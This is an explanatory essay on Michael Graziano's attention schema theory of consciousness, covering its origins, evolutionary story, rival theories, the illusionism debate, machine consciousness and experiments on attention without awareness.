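# The origins and core claims of Michael Graziano's attention schema theory of consciousness

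## How the theory arose and what it starts from

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, has developed the attention schema theory of consciousness with colleagues since about 2010. He proposes that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, which he calls an attention schema, much as it builds a model of the body. In his view, people report conscious experiences because this model describes attention but leaves out its physical workings. The model would also help the brain direct attention and keep track of what other people are attending to.

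Graziano's theory starts from two ideas that were already standard in neuroscience, one about how attention works and one about how the brain keeps track of the body.

### Attention as competition

In 1890 William James described attention as the mind taking possession of one thing among several, which makes attention a part of consciousness. In a 2018 handbook chapter, *The Attention Schema Theory of Consciousness*, Graziano sets aside this everyday sense and uses "attention" to mean a process that an experimenter can define and measure without mentioning experience. Some signals in the brain grow stronger, often at the expense of others, and the brain processes the stronger ones more deeply. People then react faster to the item those signals represent and remember it more accurately. The definition has to exclude experience because the theory uses attention to explain awareness, and that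 explanation would be circular if attention were already conscious.

Graziano takes his mechanism of attention from the biased competition theory, which Robert Desimone and John Duncan set out in 1995. Neurons inhibit one another, so when many signals are active at once, one tends to grow stronger and suppress the rest. It does not win for long, and various influences can affect which signal wins next. *A Mechanistic Theory of Consciousness* (Graziano and Webb, 2014) gives the example of a pile of change on a table. A dime may win because light sparkles off it, which is a bottom-up influence because it comes from the stimulus. It may also win because the person is looking for dimes, which is a top-down influence because it comes from a current goal. Either way, the brain's representation of the dime grows stronger and has more effect on memory, decisions and movement.

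The same kind of competition takes place at every stage of processing, starting in the circuitry of the eye, and it extends to sounds, thoughts, memories and emotions. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, call this whole process "attention", whereas many researchers use the word only for top-down control. Attention in their sense can be overt, when someone turns toward a thing, or covert, when the brain processes a thing more deeply without the person turning or moving their eyes.

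### The arm under the table

When a person puts a hand under a table, out of sight, the felt position of the arm begins to drift within about half a minute. Graziano (2014) uses this illusion in *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness* to introduce the body schema, the brain's internal model of the body's shape, position and movement. An internal model is a set of information that describes something and helps to predict it. The brain keeps the body schema up to date using vision, touch and other senses, and needs it to move well. If the schema puts the arm in the wrong place, the brain selects muscle forces suited to the wrong starting position, and the reach misses.

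The schema also leaves out a great deal. It covers the outer surface of the body, the hinged structure of the limbs and the way the joints move, but not where muscles attach or which proteins pull on each other. Graziano and Webb imagine an alien scientist who can read a person's body schema but has no body to dissect. The alien would conclude that human limbs move by magic, because the schema includes no mechanism for moving them. A more faithful model would take more time, energy and neurons, and a rough one that updates quickly is usually good enough.

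Graziano's central assumption is that the brain models attention as it models the arm. An attention schema would describe how attention settles on something, shifts, and affects what a person will remember and do. It would contain nothing about neurons or inhibition, so people who relied on it to describe themselves could not report any mechanism. The body schema has stronger support, including illusions and the clumsy movements that follow damage to particular parts of the parietal lobe. Graziano first proposed the attention schema as an inference from the body schema.

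### What Graziano means by awareness

Graziano uses "awareness", "consciousness" and "subjective experience" interchangeably to mean something narrower than the whole contents of a mind. In *A conceptual framework for consciousness* (2022), he compares the mind to a bucket of items such as memories, decisions and perceptions. He asks about the bucket itself, that is, how people come to experience any item at all.

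He excludes two other uses of the word. Most people are "aware" that paper comes from trees, but until someone mentions it, the fact is only stored in memory and they aren't experiencing it. The other use is what psychologists call objective awareness, which requires only that information enters a system and affects its behaviour, so that, as Graziano remarks, even a microwave oven is aware that it must stop in thirty seconds.

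Experimenters can separate objective from subjective awareness by asking a person to judge the colour or position of a stimulus, and then asking whether the person saw it or was guessing. Patients with blindsight, a condition that follows brain damage, insist that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet their guesses about what is there are better than chance, sometimes by a wide margin. They have lost subjective awareness, the kind the theory is supposed to explain. Researchers always measure this kind by what a person reports, and much of the later argument over the theory stems from that choice.

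### From other minds to one's own attention

According to a profile in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, Graziano spent roughly the first ten years of his career studying how the brain understands and reacts to the space around the body, and about another ten studying how it controls movement. He turned to consciousness in 2008 and found the leading theories unsatisfying. Bernard Baars, for instance, held that information becomes conscious when it gains access to a "global workspace", a kind of stage in the brain. Graziano thought that this theory and its rivals offered only a partial explanation, followed by a bare assertion that consciousness happened.

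Graziano first attempted a better account in a popular book, *God, Soul, Mind, Brain* (2010). Fellow neuroscientists pressed him to publish a version in a peer-reviewed journal, and he wrote it with his wife, Sabine Kastner, a Princeton psychologist who studies attention.

Graziano and Kastner (2011), in *Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience*, state their hypothesis in five points. First, when someone asserts "I am conscious of X", some system in the brain must have computed the information behind the assertion, including the information about consciousness as well as about X. Second, people constantly work out what others are aware of, and the awareness they attribute to another person is their reconstruction of that person's attention. Third, and most important to the hypothesis, the machinery that computes "Bill is aware of X" also computes "I am aware of X".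 Fourth, awareness is a perceptual model, richer than a verbal statement, and it includes a location, so awareness seems to be inside a particular person. Fifth, people have fuller and more continuous data about themselves than about anyone else, so their model of their own awareness is more detailed.

The article's running example is a man called Abel, who watches Bill look at a coffee cup. In Bill's brain, signals compete in a complicated way. Abel's brain represents this as something much simpler, an awareness that comes out of Bill and lands on the cup. Graziano and Kastner then suppose that Abel and Bill are the same man, who applies his social machinery to himself and reports that he is aware of the cup. They place much of that machinery in two neighbouring regions, the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and the superior temporal sulcus (STS),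 a groove in the temporal lobe.

In 2011, Graziano and Kastner treated awareness as a product of the brain systems that perceive other minds. Control of attention played little part in that account, and they assigned it mainly to a different network, in the parietal and frontal lobes. In their reply to commentators, however, they suggested that awareness might also help to guide attention.

The 2011 article uses the term "a perceptual model of attention" rather than "attention schema". Graziano had adopted the newer name by 2013, when he published *Consciousness and the Social Brain*, a fuller statement of the theory for lay and academic readers. The following year he wrote, "We termed it the attention schema". Graziano (2019) dates the first description of the attention schema theory to eight years earlier, which is correct for the idea, though the name came about two years later.

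Soon after the theory got its name, its emphasis shifted from social cognition to the control of attention. In 2014 Graziano and Taylor Webb, also of Princeton, introduced the schema as a means of regulating attention and listed social cognition among the functions it may have acquired later. Their 2015 article usually gets the credit for this shift. It opens with the proposal that a brain directs its attention better if it has a simplified model of attention, an argument borrowed from control engineering. It mentions social cognition briefly and refers the reader elsewhere. The proposed order of evolution changed too. In 2011 Graziano and Kastner made no assumption about whether perception of oneself or of others came first, and guessed that the two evolved together. *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness* proposes that the brain modeled its own attention first and applied the model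 to other creatures later.

In 2022 Graziano gave a different account of the theory's origin, writing that the proposal was originally meant to explain people's skilful control of attention, not consciousness. That is hard to reconcile with the 2011 article, which has consciousness in its title and begins from the assertion "I am conscious of X". It fits the papers from 2014 onward much better. The social side of the theory also remained in later work. In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) again take what they call a social cognition approach.

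The shift gave the schema a job in animals with little social life, and so made room for a longer history.

### The evolutionary account

Graziano tells that history in *Rethinking Consciousness*, which W. W. Norton published in October 2019. The chapter that Literary Hub published as *The Octopus, an Alien Among Us* begins with sponges. Sponges have no nervous system, but they share with people at least 25 genes that help structure the human nervous system. Their last common ancestor with us lived between about 700 and 600 million years ago. Jellyfish, which may have split off as early as 650 million years ago, do have neurons. An early nervous system may have done little, as in hydras, tiny relatives of jellyfish, where a touch in one place makes the whole animal twitch.

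The next step is a nervous system that can boost some signals over others. In the compound eye of a crab, each active neuron suppresses its neighbours, so a blurry spot of light registers as a bright point with a dark ring around it. Graziano counts this as the simplest case of attention. Crabs are arthropods, a group that branched off about 600 million years ago. Fossil eyes of trilobites, extinct arthropods that lived as early as 540 million years ago, show a similar mosaic of detectors.

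Physiological evidence supports this part of the story, since biologists have studied hydras and crab eyes directly. Trilobite fossils preserve detectors but not the connections between them, so the competition in a trilobite's eye is a reasonable inference. The dates are approximate. In 2014 Graziano put the hydra branch at roughly 550 million years ago, while *From Sponge to Human* (Graziano and Webb, 2017) allows for 700 million. Because crabs, flies, birds and primates all boost signals selectively, Graziano makes what he calls an educated guess that a common ancestor did too. But he and Webb also describe such competition as a natural outcome of the way neurons excite and inhibit one another, in which case several lineages could have evolved it separately.

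Coordinating an animal requires signals from all its senses to compete in one place, not just an eye that sharpens its own image. Graziano says nobody knows when such centralised attention first appeared, partly because nobody is certain which invertebrates have it. He thinks insects probably do and slugs probably don't. The case is clearer for vertebrates, which have a structure called the optic tectum (in mammals, the superior colliculus) that helps to turn the eyes, head and body toward whatever stands out. Anatomists have found it in every vertebrate they have examined for it, from lampreys to birds, so Graziano and Webb date it to the beginning of the vertebrates, about 520 million years ago.

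Covert attention comes next, along with the cortex. The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2019), in *Review of Rethinking Consciousness*, reports that the book traces the cortex from mammal-like reptiles of 300 million years ago, and the 2017 chapter gives the same figure. Living reptiles and birds have a probable counterpart to the cortex, the wulst. Graziano and Webb concede that its role in controlling attention is unknown. Birds certainly have good top-down control of attention, but the evidence doesn't show which structure provides it.

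The account of the schema itself is more conjectural. In *A New Theory Explains How Consciousness Evolved*, a 2016 essay for The Atlantic, Graziano argues that the tectum needs a model only of concrete things like the eyes and the head. The cortex shifts its focus with no outward movement, so it needs to model something more abstract, and that model is the attention schema. Lizards and crows are thought to have one because a good controller of attention ought to. For the same reason, Graziano and Webb expect almost every animal with a nervous system to have some simple schema, though they suggest that awareness as people usually conceive of it may be limited to reptiles, birds and mammals.

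Two of Graziano's thought experiments show how much depends on that assumption. In 2016 he imagined a speech device with access to the attention schema in a crocodile's wulst. Jerry Coyne, the biologist who runs the blog Why Evolution Is True, called the argument "a bit tortuous" in *Has the evolution of consciousness been explained?* (2016), understandably, since it assumes from the start that the crocodile has the schema. In his 2019 book, Graziano imagined connecting a similar device to an octopus, whose ancestors evolved a complex brain independently of ours. The device might report that there is a fish, or that turning the lid opens a jar. Graziano cannot say whether it would report an experience of the fish, because nobody knows what an octopus's models of itself contain.

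The social use of the schema is harder still to date. In 2014 Graziano suggested that it might have begun with the first primates, some 65 million years ago, or much earlier. By 2022 he was including crows among the animals that use it this way. In his account, language came last, much more recently, when human ancestors became able to form beliefs from the contents of their models and to make claims to one another about them.

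## How a model of attention makes a brain claim awareness

In Graziano's account, animals had attention schemas long before any of them could talk. His explanation of consciousness concerns what happened once people could describe themselves. It is an argument about where their statements about awareness come from, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can believe or report something only if the brain holds information describing it.
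2. People believe and report that they are aware of things, so their brains must hold information describing awareness.
3. The brain's models are simplified, and leave out most of the physical detail of the things they represent.
4. The brain has a model of attention. Without neurons or competing signals in it, that model describes a mental grasp of things that has no physical mechanism.
5. People who rely on this model to describe themselves will therefore claim to have a non-physical awareness.

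In 2022 Graziano defended the starting point with an example. Someone who is hallucinating can insist that there is an apple on the table when there isn't one, but nobody can insist on it without information about an apple somewhere in the brain, even if real apples are present. A brain can also have something that its owner knows nothing about. *Consciousness and the attention schema* (Graziano, 2020) gives the example of the pattern of blood flow in the brain, which changes constantly. As far as anyone knows, the brain has no model of this pattern that people can consult, so nobody can look inward and describe it.

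Graziano concludes that being conscious wouldn't by itself explain why people believe they are conscious, because information about the experience would still have to reach the parts of the brain that produce speech. In *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024), he calls this the problem of "Arrow B". Arrow A is the familiar puzzle of how neurons could produce a feeling, and Arrow B is how the feeling could then act on neurons so that people can talk about it. He thinks Arrow B would require cells that detect feeling the way the eye's rods and cones detect light, and nobody has found any.

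Arrow B is a serious problem for anyone who thinks experience is something over and above brain activity, but much less of one for someone who thinks experience is a kind of brain activity, since brain activity affects other neurons in ordinary ways. Graziano rules out this reply by requiring the cells to detect the feeling itself and not the physical process behind it, which assumes the two are different. So the argument gives good reason to think the brain holds information about awareness, but it doesn't show that awareness is nothing more than that information. Graziano himself wrote in 2022 that his principle about information "does not deny the existence of conscious experience".

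### The apple, the self and attention

Graziano and Webb consider a person who is looking at an apple and attending to it. They call the brain's visual model of the apple V. With V alone, the person could report that there is a round, red apple and where it is, but V contains no information about anyone seeing it.

If the brain also has S, a model of the self, the person could describe their own body and say that they are standing in front of an apple. But the brain would still hold two separate sets of facts, one about the person and one about the apple. If someone asked "Are you aware of the apple?", the brain would have no information about what the question meant.

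The missing part is A, the model of attention, which describes the relation between the self and the apple. Once the brain joins S, A and V into one larger representation, the person can say "I am aware of the apple". Several older theories trace consciousness to this kind of joining. Graziano and Webb agree that it is necessary but deny that it is enough, because the brain has to compute information about awareness before it can join it to anything else.

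Blindsight is probably the nearest real case to V without A, and Graziano (2019) uses it that way in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*. But the fit is loose, because people with blindsight regard their answers as guesses, and the apple example gives no reason why a person with V alone should feel unsure.

To explain why A would describe something so ethereal, Graziano suggests starting from a textbook account of attention and deleting whatever the brain has no use for. He first removes neurons, synapses and inhibition, then the pathways through the brain, then the technical distinctions between kinds of attention. What remains is "an amorphous 'thing' inside of me". It can take hold of an apple, or of the thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and whatever it holds becomes vivid and available for choice and memory. This resembles how people talk about awareness, but some of the resemblance is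 built in, because Graziano infers what is in the model largely from how people talk.

### Colour as a simplified model of light

Graziano and Webb compare awareness with colour. An apple reflects a complicated mixture of wavelengths, and the visual system reduces this to one simple property, red, which it attaches to the apple's shape and position. They propose that the brain similarly reduces the complicated process of attention to a simple property, awareness, and attaches it to whatever the person is attending to.

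Graziano's favourite example is white light, because the brain's model of it is so far from the facts. Newton discovered in 1672 that white light is a mixture of colours, but the visual system represents it as plenty of brightness and hardly any colour. It still looks pure even to people who know it is a mixture. Physicists don't have to explain how the colours are removed from white light, because they aren't removed. Graziano thinks that scientists likewise don't have to find something in the brain with exactly the properties that people ascribe to consciousness.

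Graziano and Webb acknowledge that the comparison has limits. A patch of colour has a definite place, often a sharp edge, and a brightness and saturation that an experimenter can specify. Awareness has none of these properties, and people locate it only vaguely, inside the head.

Most people can also accept without much distress that apples are not red in quite the way they look, but very few can accept that they have no inner experience of red. Graziano explains this difference with a thought experiment about a girl who pretends to be a puppy. She says "I'm a puppy", but her sight, memories and body schema all indicate that she is a girl. If a scientist altered all of these to fit a puppy, she would believe she was one. Someone might make her doubt it by pointing out that puppies don't understand English, but she would still feel like a puppy. Graziano thinks that, like her, people can accept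 his theory intellectually while a model they can't switch off keeps supplying the older belief.

The brain's model of attention is automatic, which explains why argument can't dislodge people's conviction that they are aware. But the visual model of white light is just as automatic, and people defend the purity of white light much less passionately. Graziano and colleagues add that the brain tags some of its contents as real and others as imagined, and tags awareness as real. It presumably tags colour as real too, so the difference in passion still needs explaining.

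### Rival theories and the case for attention

In their "standard model" article, Graziano and colleagues try to fit several of their theory's main rivals together rather than replace them. To do so, they divide consciousness into i-consciousness (i for information), which is the selected information that the brain processes most deeply, and m-consciousness (m for mysterious), which is the extra, intangible experience that people say comes with it.

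Graziano and colleagues consider global workspace theory a good account of i-consciousness. When signals about an apple become strong enough, they spread through networks that serve speech, memory, movement and decisions, so the person can talk about the apple and reach for it. But this information is all about the apple, so it gives the person no grounds for adding "and I have an experience of it". Graziano and colleagues propose that those grounds come from a model the brain builds of the workspace itself. They compare the workspace to a soup pot that receives ingredients cooked elsewhere. The visual system contributes information about the apple, and another network contributes a crude description of the pot.

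A model of the workspace represents how the brain handles information, which brings Graziano's theory close to the higher-order thought theory that the philosopher David Rosenthal and others have developed. They hold, roughly, that a person is conscious of something when they have a thought about their own mental state of perceiving it. Graziano agrees that an attention schema is higher-order in this sense, but it is automatic, like the body schema. He disagrees with some higher-order theorists, who think that a perception becomes a conscious experience once a higher-order thought is directed at it. He thinks this leaves unexplained how the perception becomes conscious.

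The merger favors Graziano's theory, since it keeps the mechanisms that the other theorists describe but drops the claim that these mechanisms produce experience, which for many of those theorists was the point. In commentaries on the article, Rosenthal and several others objected that people actually have consciousness rather than just thinking they do.

In 2024 Graziano argued that almost any theory of consciousness could be rebuilt in this way. Each rebuilt theory would start with a real process in the brain, then suppose that the brain models it crudely and that people report what the model describes. One of his examples is integrated information theory, whose supporters hold that consciousness arises when a system's information is highly integrated. In his version, the brain would model its own level of integration and people would report the result as experience. He admits that it isn't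 clear whether neurons could detect integration or how tracking it would help an animal. The workspace version is more plausible, because a model of the workspace could help people guide their own behaviour. He suggests that attention, the workspace and integrated information are partial descriptions of one process, the "deep, selective processing" of information in the cortex.

This is generous to the rivals, but it also shows that the argument about reports would work just as well with some other process in place of attention. In 2022 Graziano wrote that if his two principles about information and simplified models are true, "then the present approach is correct". That establishes at most the general framework. He needs another kind of evidence to show that the process is attention, and in 2024 he set three conditions the process must meet: it must be able to affect neurons, resemble awareness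 as people describe it, and change when their reports of awareness change.

Attention tracks awareness closely. Like awareness, it is selective, comes in degrees, applies to thoughts and emotions as well as sights, and affects what people do next. People who pay no attention to an object in plain view often fail to notice it. Memory and decision-making don't track awareness this way, since a person can be just as conscious while recalling and deciding nothing.

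Others, including the philosopher David Chalmers, think that attention is too narrow. Chalmers suggests that awareness is a simplified model of mental representation in general. He points out that people find the idea of unconscious perception surprising, which would make sense if they took all perception to be conscious, whether or not they were attending. Graziano replies that reports of awareness rise and fall with attention, not with everything the brain represents. Similarly, an arm schema is a model of the arm, not of moving objects in general. Graziano's view fits the evidence better, but Chalmers is describing how awareness seems to people, and a crude model could well misrepresent its own scope.

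In the Journal of NeuroPhilosophy, the philosopher Tony Cheng cites Ned Block's view that consciousness overflows attention, meaning that people experience more than they attend to. Block's view is incompatible with Graziano's but isn't mystical, so Cheng thinks Graziano is wrong to present the choice as one between his own kind of theory and mysticism. That criticism seems fair, and it applies more strongly to the 2024 article, which allows only "magic and illusionism". Graziano's usual answer to the overflow claim is that attention in the scientific sense can spread thinly over many things at once, including things at the edge of vision. This may be right, but it would protect the theory from every counterexample unless experimenters measured attention separately from awareness.

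Lopez and Montemayor (2025) give Graziano some indirect philosophical support in *The Integrated Information Theory Needs Attention*. They argue that integrated information theory is incompatible with a view some of its supporters hold, that consciousness and attention can each occur without the other. They also argue that any theory of conscious experience must take attention into account. Their case for the importance of attention doesn't establish Graziano's more specific claim that awareness is a model of attention.

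### Experience, or only reports of it?

Chalmers named the "hard problem" of why any processing in the brain should come with experience. He later posed the "meta-problem" of why people think there is a hard problem. A solution to the meta-problem would explain what people say and believe about consciousness without assuming that they are conscious.

Graziano accepts the meta-problem as his subject. He wrote in 2019 that his theory "does not explain how a brain generates a subjective experience", only how a machine comes to make claims about itself. He regards this as a strength. In *The Attention Schema Theory of Consciousness*, he writes that his theory ends with a machine claiming to be aware, and that explaining how a machine arrives at a claim is a matter of engineering.

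Chalmers thinks a simplified inner model is probably part of the solution, but he complained that Graziano had not explained why the model should make awareness seem non-physical. The philosopher François Kammerer asked much the same question. If the schema contains nothing about physical make-up, people might be expected to think that consciousness has a weight and hardness they haven't yet discovered. Kammerer asked why they think it has neither.

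Graziano answers with a tap on the shoulder. The brain's model of the touch includes its place, pressure and duration, and nothing about taste. People don't conclude that the touch has some flavour they have yet to discover. Taste just doesn't apply to it. He thinks that weight and hardness fail to apply to awareness in the same way, because the attention schema has no place for them. (It does include one physical property, a rough location inside the body, which is why awareness seems to haunt the head like a ghost.)

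This clever answer meets Kammerer's question as he put it, but it does less well against another of Chalmers's points, about belief. People can tell that they believe Paris is the capital of France without any access to the neurons involved. Weight and hardness don't apply to that belief either. Yet hardly anyone finds it mysterious in the way that pain or the look of red is. Something more than missing physical detail must set experience apart. Graziano could say that only attention has the vivid, grasping character that people ascribe to awareness, but then much of the explanation would rest on that vividness, and he would have to show how a model comes to describe it.

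Chalmers also asked whether awareness, in this theory, is the attention schema or the thing the schema describes. In 2011 Graziano and Kastner had leaned toward the schema, likening it to phenomenal consciousness, the philosophers' term for experience as it feels to the person who has it. Graziano seemed to hold the same view in his 2020 reply to commentators, where he called m-consciousness "closely related" to phenomenal consciousness and described it as a picture that the brain builds. But Graziano and colleagues had also written that m-consciousness "does not exist as such", and had compared it to the flat, simplified city that a map depicts.

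The brain's model of attention exists, but the awareness it describes does not, just as a map exists but the flat city it shows does not. If experience is the model, then it is real and consists of a certain kind of information, and the theory explains what experience is. If experience is what the model describes, then nobody has any, and the theory explains why people think they do. Graziano's later papers mostly take the second view. By 2024 he was rejecting the question, and said that looking for the place where consciousness resides is like looking for the part of a car that holds its "drive-around essence". His position seems to have changed gradually since 2011, though he sometimes returns to his earlier wording.

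The second course is close to illusionism, the view that consciousness as people describe it does not exist and that the task is to explain why it seems to. In 2020 Graziano preferred the word "caricature", because a caricature is a distorted picture of something real, in this case attention, drawn for a purpose. Blackmore, in *But AST really is illusionism*, thought that Graziano and his colleagues had weakened their case by not being bolder. She quotes his 2019 book, where he says that his theory is a kind of illusionism but that admitting it is "the kiss of death for a theory". In 2024 he accepted the label and called his theory the only openly illusionist one he knew of in cognitive neuroscience. He still rejects what he calls hard illusionism, in which the brain's model of consciousness represents nothing, because he doubts that evolution would have kept such a wasteful mistake in nearly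 everyone.

This account won't satisfy a person who says "I know I'm conscious because I can feel it right now". Graziano calls that argument circular, and he has a point, because a machine with the right self-description would make the same claim, so the claim alone can't settle the matter. But someone who believes in experience can accept his whole account of these reports and treat it as an account of how people come to describe real experience. If the theory is right, people's certainty that they are conscious is much weaker evidence than they suppose, though they may still be right.

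### Awareness without a self

*Self-modeling epistemic spaces and the contraction principle* (Metzinger, 2020) challenges the theory more directly. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, has himself argued for a similar idea since 1993, that the brain models its own relation to the things it perceives and thinks about. But he holds that certain states of awareness falsify Graziano's version. Experienced meditators describe "non-dual" awareness, a bare wakefulness with no sense of a self, no object, and no focus or control of attention. Metzinger also cites the complete loss of self that drugs such as DMT can cause, and some episodes of conscious experience during dreamless sleep.

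Graziano's reply to the commentators addresses these states only in general terms. A model can differ from the thing it represents, as when an amputee feels a phantom limb. He would therefore expect awareness and attention to separate occasionally, perhaps especially when people are drifting off to sleep, meditating or on drugs. He considers it more important that awareness follows attention closely most of the time.

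The phantom limb comparison can explain awareness without attention, but Metzinger says that the attention schema is missing too, and an amputee feels the limb only while the brain still has a model of it. Graziano would have to say that some of the schema survives. In the apple example, A would be active without S or V. His 2013 book describes something very similar, awareness "free floating, unattached to its subject or its object", which Metzinger quotes. This could explain what meditators report and would save the theory, but so far only the reports themselves suggest it, and Metzinger can explain them differently. He proposes that the simplest form of consciousness is a model of alertness, the brain's general readiness to pay attention, rather than a model of attention itself. "Falsifies" is too strong, because the evidence is people's descriptions of very unusual states, but he has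 found the cases that most challenge the theory.

### Machines

If awareness depends on what a system's information describes, the system need not be alive. Graziano and Webb's *Understanding Consciousness by Building It* introduces the theory by asking how to build a machine with subjective awareness. Graziano and colleagues later sketched one with three networks: one that attends to visual signals, one that models this attention, and one that turns the contents of both into speech. They say this machine "does not experience anything" but would think and claim that it did, and they propose that human brains have the same kind of architecture. In 2024 Graziano wrote that everything in his argument could apply to an artificial neural network, and that artificial consciousness will come if it is possible, "if it is not already here". A machine's claim to be conscious would not be enough to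 show that it is. The girl who plays at being a puppy also makes a claim, and by the same reasoning a chatbot that learned to say "I am aware" from human writing need not have any model of attention. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed fourteen indicators of consciousness in AI systems that do not rely on such claims. The one they took from Graziano's theory is a predictive model that represents the system's current state of attention and allows the system to control it.

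## How the model is supposed to help control attention

Graziano borrowed an argument from control engineering. In model-based control, engineers control a complicated system by using a model of its current state and of how it responds to commands. Graziano and Webb use the arm as an example. A brain could learn to grasp a cup by trying out muscle forces and repeating the ones that worked, but it might have to start again whenever the cup moved. With a model of where the arm is and how forces move it, the brain can plan many different movements, including ones it has never made.

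Attention poses a similar problem because outside events can move it. A flash or a loud noise can change which signals dominate in the brain, much as someone can knock an arm off course. The brain then has to adjust which signals it strengthens and which it suppresses. Graziano thinks it does this with a schema that describes where attention is now and predicts how it is likely to shift and what will follow. Such predictions have other uses. Graziano and Webb give the example of people on a diet, who know not to stand next to the dessert tray all night.

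### The good regulator theorem

In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970), Roger Conant and Ross Ashby formalized the idea that good control requires a model. They considered a regulator that responds to the states of some system. The state and the response together produce an outcome, and the regulator's job is to keep the outcomes as uniform as possible. They measured the variety of outcomes by their entropy, H = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. H is zero if the outcome is always the same.

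They proved that the simplest regulator that makes H as small as possible always gives the same response to the same state of the system. Suppose it sometimes gave two different responses to one state. If these led to different outcomes, the regulator could lower H by always giving the response whose outcome was already at least as common as the other. If they led to the same outcome, switching between them would be a needless complication.

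In the theorem, "model" means only this function. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it has such a function, but hardly anyone would say it contains a description of the room. The theorem also applies only to the best possible regulator, which human attention surely isn't.

Graziano's theory needs much more than the theorem provides, because the attention schema has to describe attention in a form that other parts of the brain, including those responsible for speech, can use. A large set of learned reflexes could satisfy the theorem and still leave people with nothing to report. In 2022 Graziano argued that because the human brain controls attention well, "it therefore must have an attention schema". The theorem doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The better argument is that the brain can use one description of attention for many goals, which makes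 a schema plausible but doesn't show that the brain has one.

### When the controller misses a pull

A made-up example shows what a description of attention could add. Attention can move along a line, with 0 straight ahead. It starts at 0, a sudden cue pulls it to +3, and the target is at −3. The controller calculates how far to shift attention by subtracting its estimate of attention's current position from the target's position.

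If the controller has registered the pull, it calculates a shift of −3 − 3 = −6, and attention lands on the target. If it still estimates 0, it calculates a shift of −3 − 0 = −3, and attention moves from +3 only to 0. The shift misses by the same amount as the estimate was off, as a reach does when the body schema puts the arm in the wrong place.

The example assumes that the brain shifts attention relative to its current location. If the brain can instead strengthen signals at −3, which is closer to how biased competition works, it doesn't need to know where attention started. Knowing how strongly the cue was competing would still help, but a rough measure of the cue's strength might be enough.

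Graziano connects this kind of error to awareness. In his theory, a person is aware of a cue when the attention schema represents the attention the cue draws. If the schema fails to represent that attention, the person will report seeing nothing and will have trouble controlling it, because both report and control depend on the schema. The cue can still draw attention from the bottom up, just as a shove moves an arm whether or not the brain is tracking the arm. So people should be able to attend to something without being aware of it, but they should control that attention poorly.

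### Attention to things people don't see

Some of the earliest evidence for attention without awareness came from a man with blindsight. Graziano and Webb describe experiments in which directing his attention to a place in his blind field improved his performance there, though he still saw nothing. Attention and awareness therefore can't be the same thing.

The same patient also presents a difficulty for Graziano. In *Attention without awareness in blindsight* (1999), Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Lawrence Weiskrantz reported that a cue in the blind field could direct his attention to a place away from the cue. Graziano's theory seems to predict that this kind of controlled shift should fail without awareness. But the patient was a single case, and he had lived with his injury since childhood, so his brain may have adapted in unusual ways.

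Peter McCormick's *Orienting attention without awareness* (1997) reported the result that Graziano would expect from people with normal sight. McCormick flashed a cue on one side of a screen when the target was more likely to appear on the other. When people saw the cue, they could shift their attention to the opposite side to prepare for the target. When they didn't see it, their attention stayed on the cue's side and they performed worse. This is close to the example with +3 and −3, but it has a simpler explanation. The cue was the only clue to where the target would be, so people had no reason to shift their attention when they missed it.

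That explanation doesn't work for distractors, which people only have to ignore. Tsushima, Sasaki and Watanabe (2006), in *Greater disruption due to failure of inhibitory control on an ambiguous distractor*, gave people a task at the centre of a screen while dots moved in the background. The dots disrupted the task more when their motion was too weak to notice than when people could see it. Brain scans showed that the weaker motion produced more activity in the visual cortex but less in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which the experimenters took as a sign that the brain wasn't suppressing the motion effectively.

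This result is striking but may not be dependable. *Detecting (Un)seen Change* tested a similar prediction in 19 people, using a letter task with moving dots behind it. People detected 74% of the targets with the weak motion and 70% with the strong motion, but also gave more false alarms with the weak motion. Neither their reaction times nor d′, a measure of accuracy that combines hits and false alarms, differed significantly. The task was different and the group was small, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding.

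### Testing the prediction directly

Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016) tested the theory in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*. They flashed a white spot to the left or right of centre for about 50 milliseconds. Rings then appeared on both sides, with a tilted line in one of them. People had to report the tilt, and the experimenters measured how much faster they did so when the line was on the same side as the spot. People reported seeing the spot on 30% of trials when the rings came straight after it, and on 80% when there was a 50-millisecond gap.

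The experimenters tested 75 people, 15 at each of five delays between 165 and 590 milliseconds. Attention to a visible spot was fairly steady across the delays. Attention to a hidden spot varied much more, and at 270 milliseconds it was stronger than attention to a visible one. Another 75 people did the same task, but nobody asked them whether they had seen the spot, so the spot no longer mattered to them. In this group, attention had moved away from a visible spot by 485 milliseconds, a well-known effect called inhibition of return, while attention to a hidden spot only faded.

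The comparison between these two groups is probably the best evidence in the article. People who could see the spot held their attention on it if it was relevant and withdrew it if it wasn't. Among those who couldn't see it, relevance made no significant difference to attention at any delay.

In another experiment, 26 people looked for a faint dot that was sometimes visible and sometimes not. The dot's contrast affected their attention more when they missed the dot. The theory predicts this result if awareness helps the brain resist outside influences. The experimenters measured attention only 50 milliseconds after the dot appeared, too soon for anyone to have made a conscious decision about it. This helps answer the objection that awareness improves control simply because people can decide what to do about things they notice.

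Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020) dealt with that objection differently in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*. They flashed a ring at one of ten places on a screen, and half a second later a tilted line appeared at or near it. The line appeared on the same side of the ring in 70% of trials, on the opposite side in 15%, and at the ring's position in 15%. People could learn to shift their attention toward the likelier side without noticing that they had learned anything.

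| What people were aware of | People | Faster at the ring's position than beside it | Faster on the likelier side than on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ring and the rule | 28 | 7.3 ms | 8.9 ms |
| The ring but not the rule | 25 | 13.8 ms | 10.4 ms |
| Neither | 27 | 7.4 ms | 3.8 ms (not significant) |

People who saw the ring learned the rule even though they couldn't describe it, so their shift of attention wasn't a conscious strategy. When the experimenters hid the ring, it still drew attention, but the learned shift was no longer statistically significant. Both results fit the theory. People need to be aware of the ring because the shift starts from the attention it draws, but they don't need to be aware of the rule because the task doesn't require them to control their attention to the rule.

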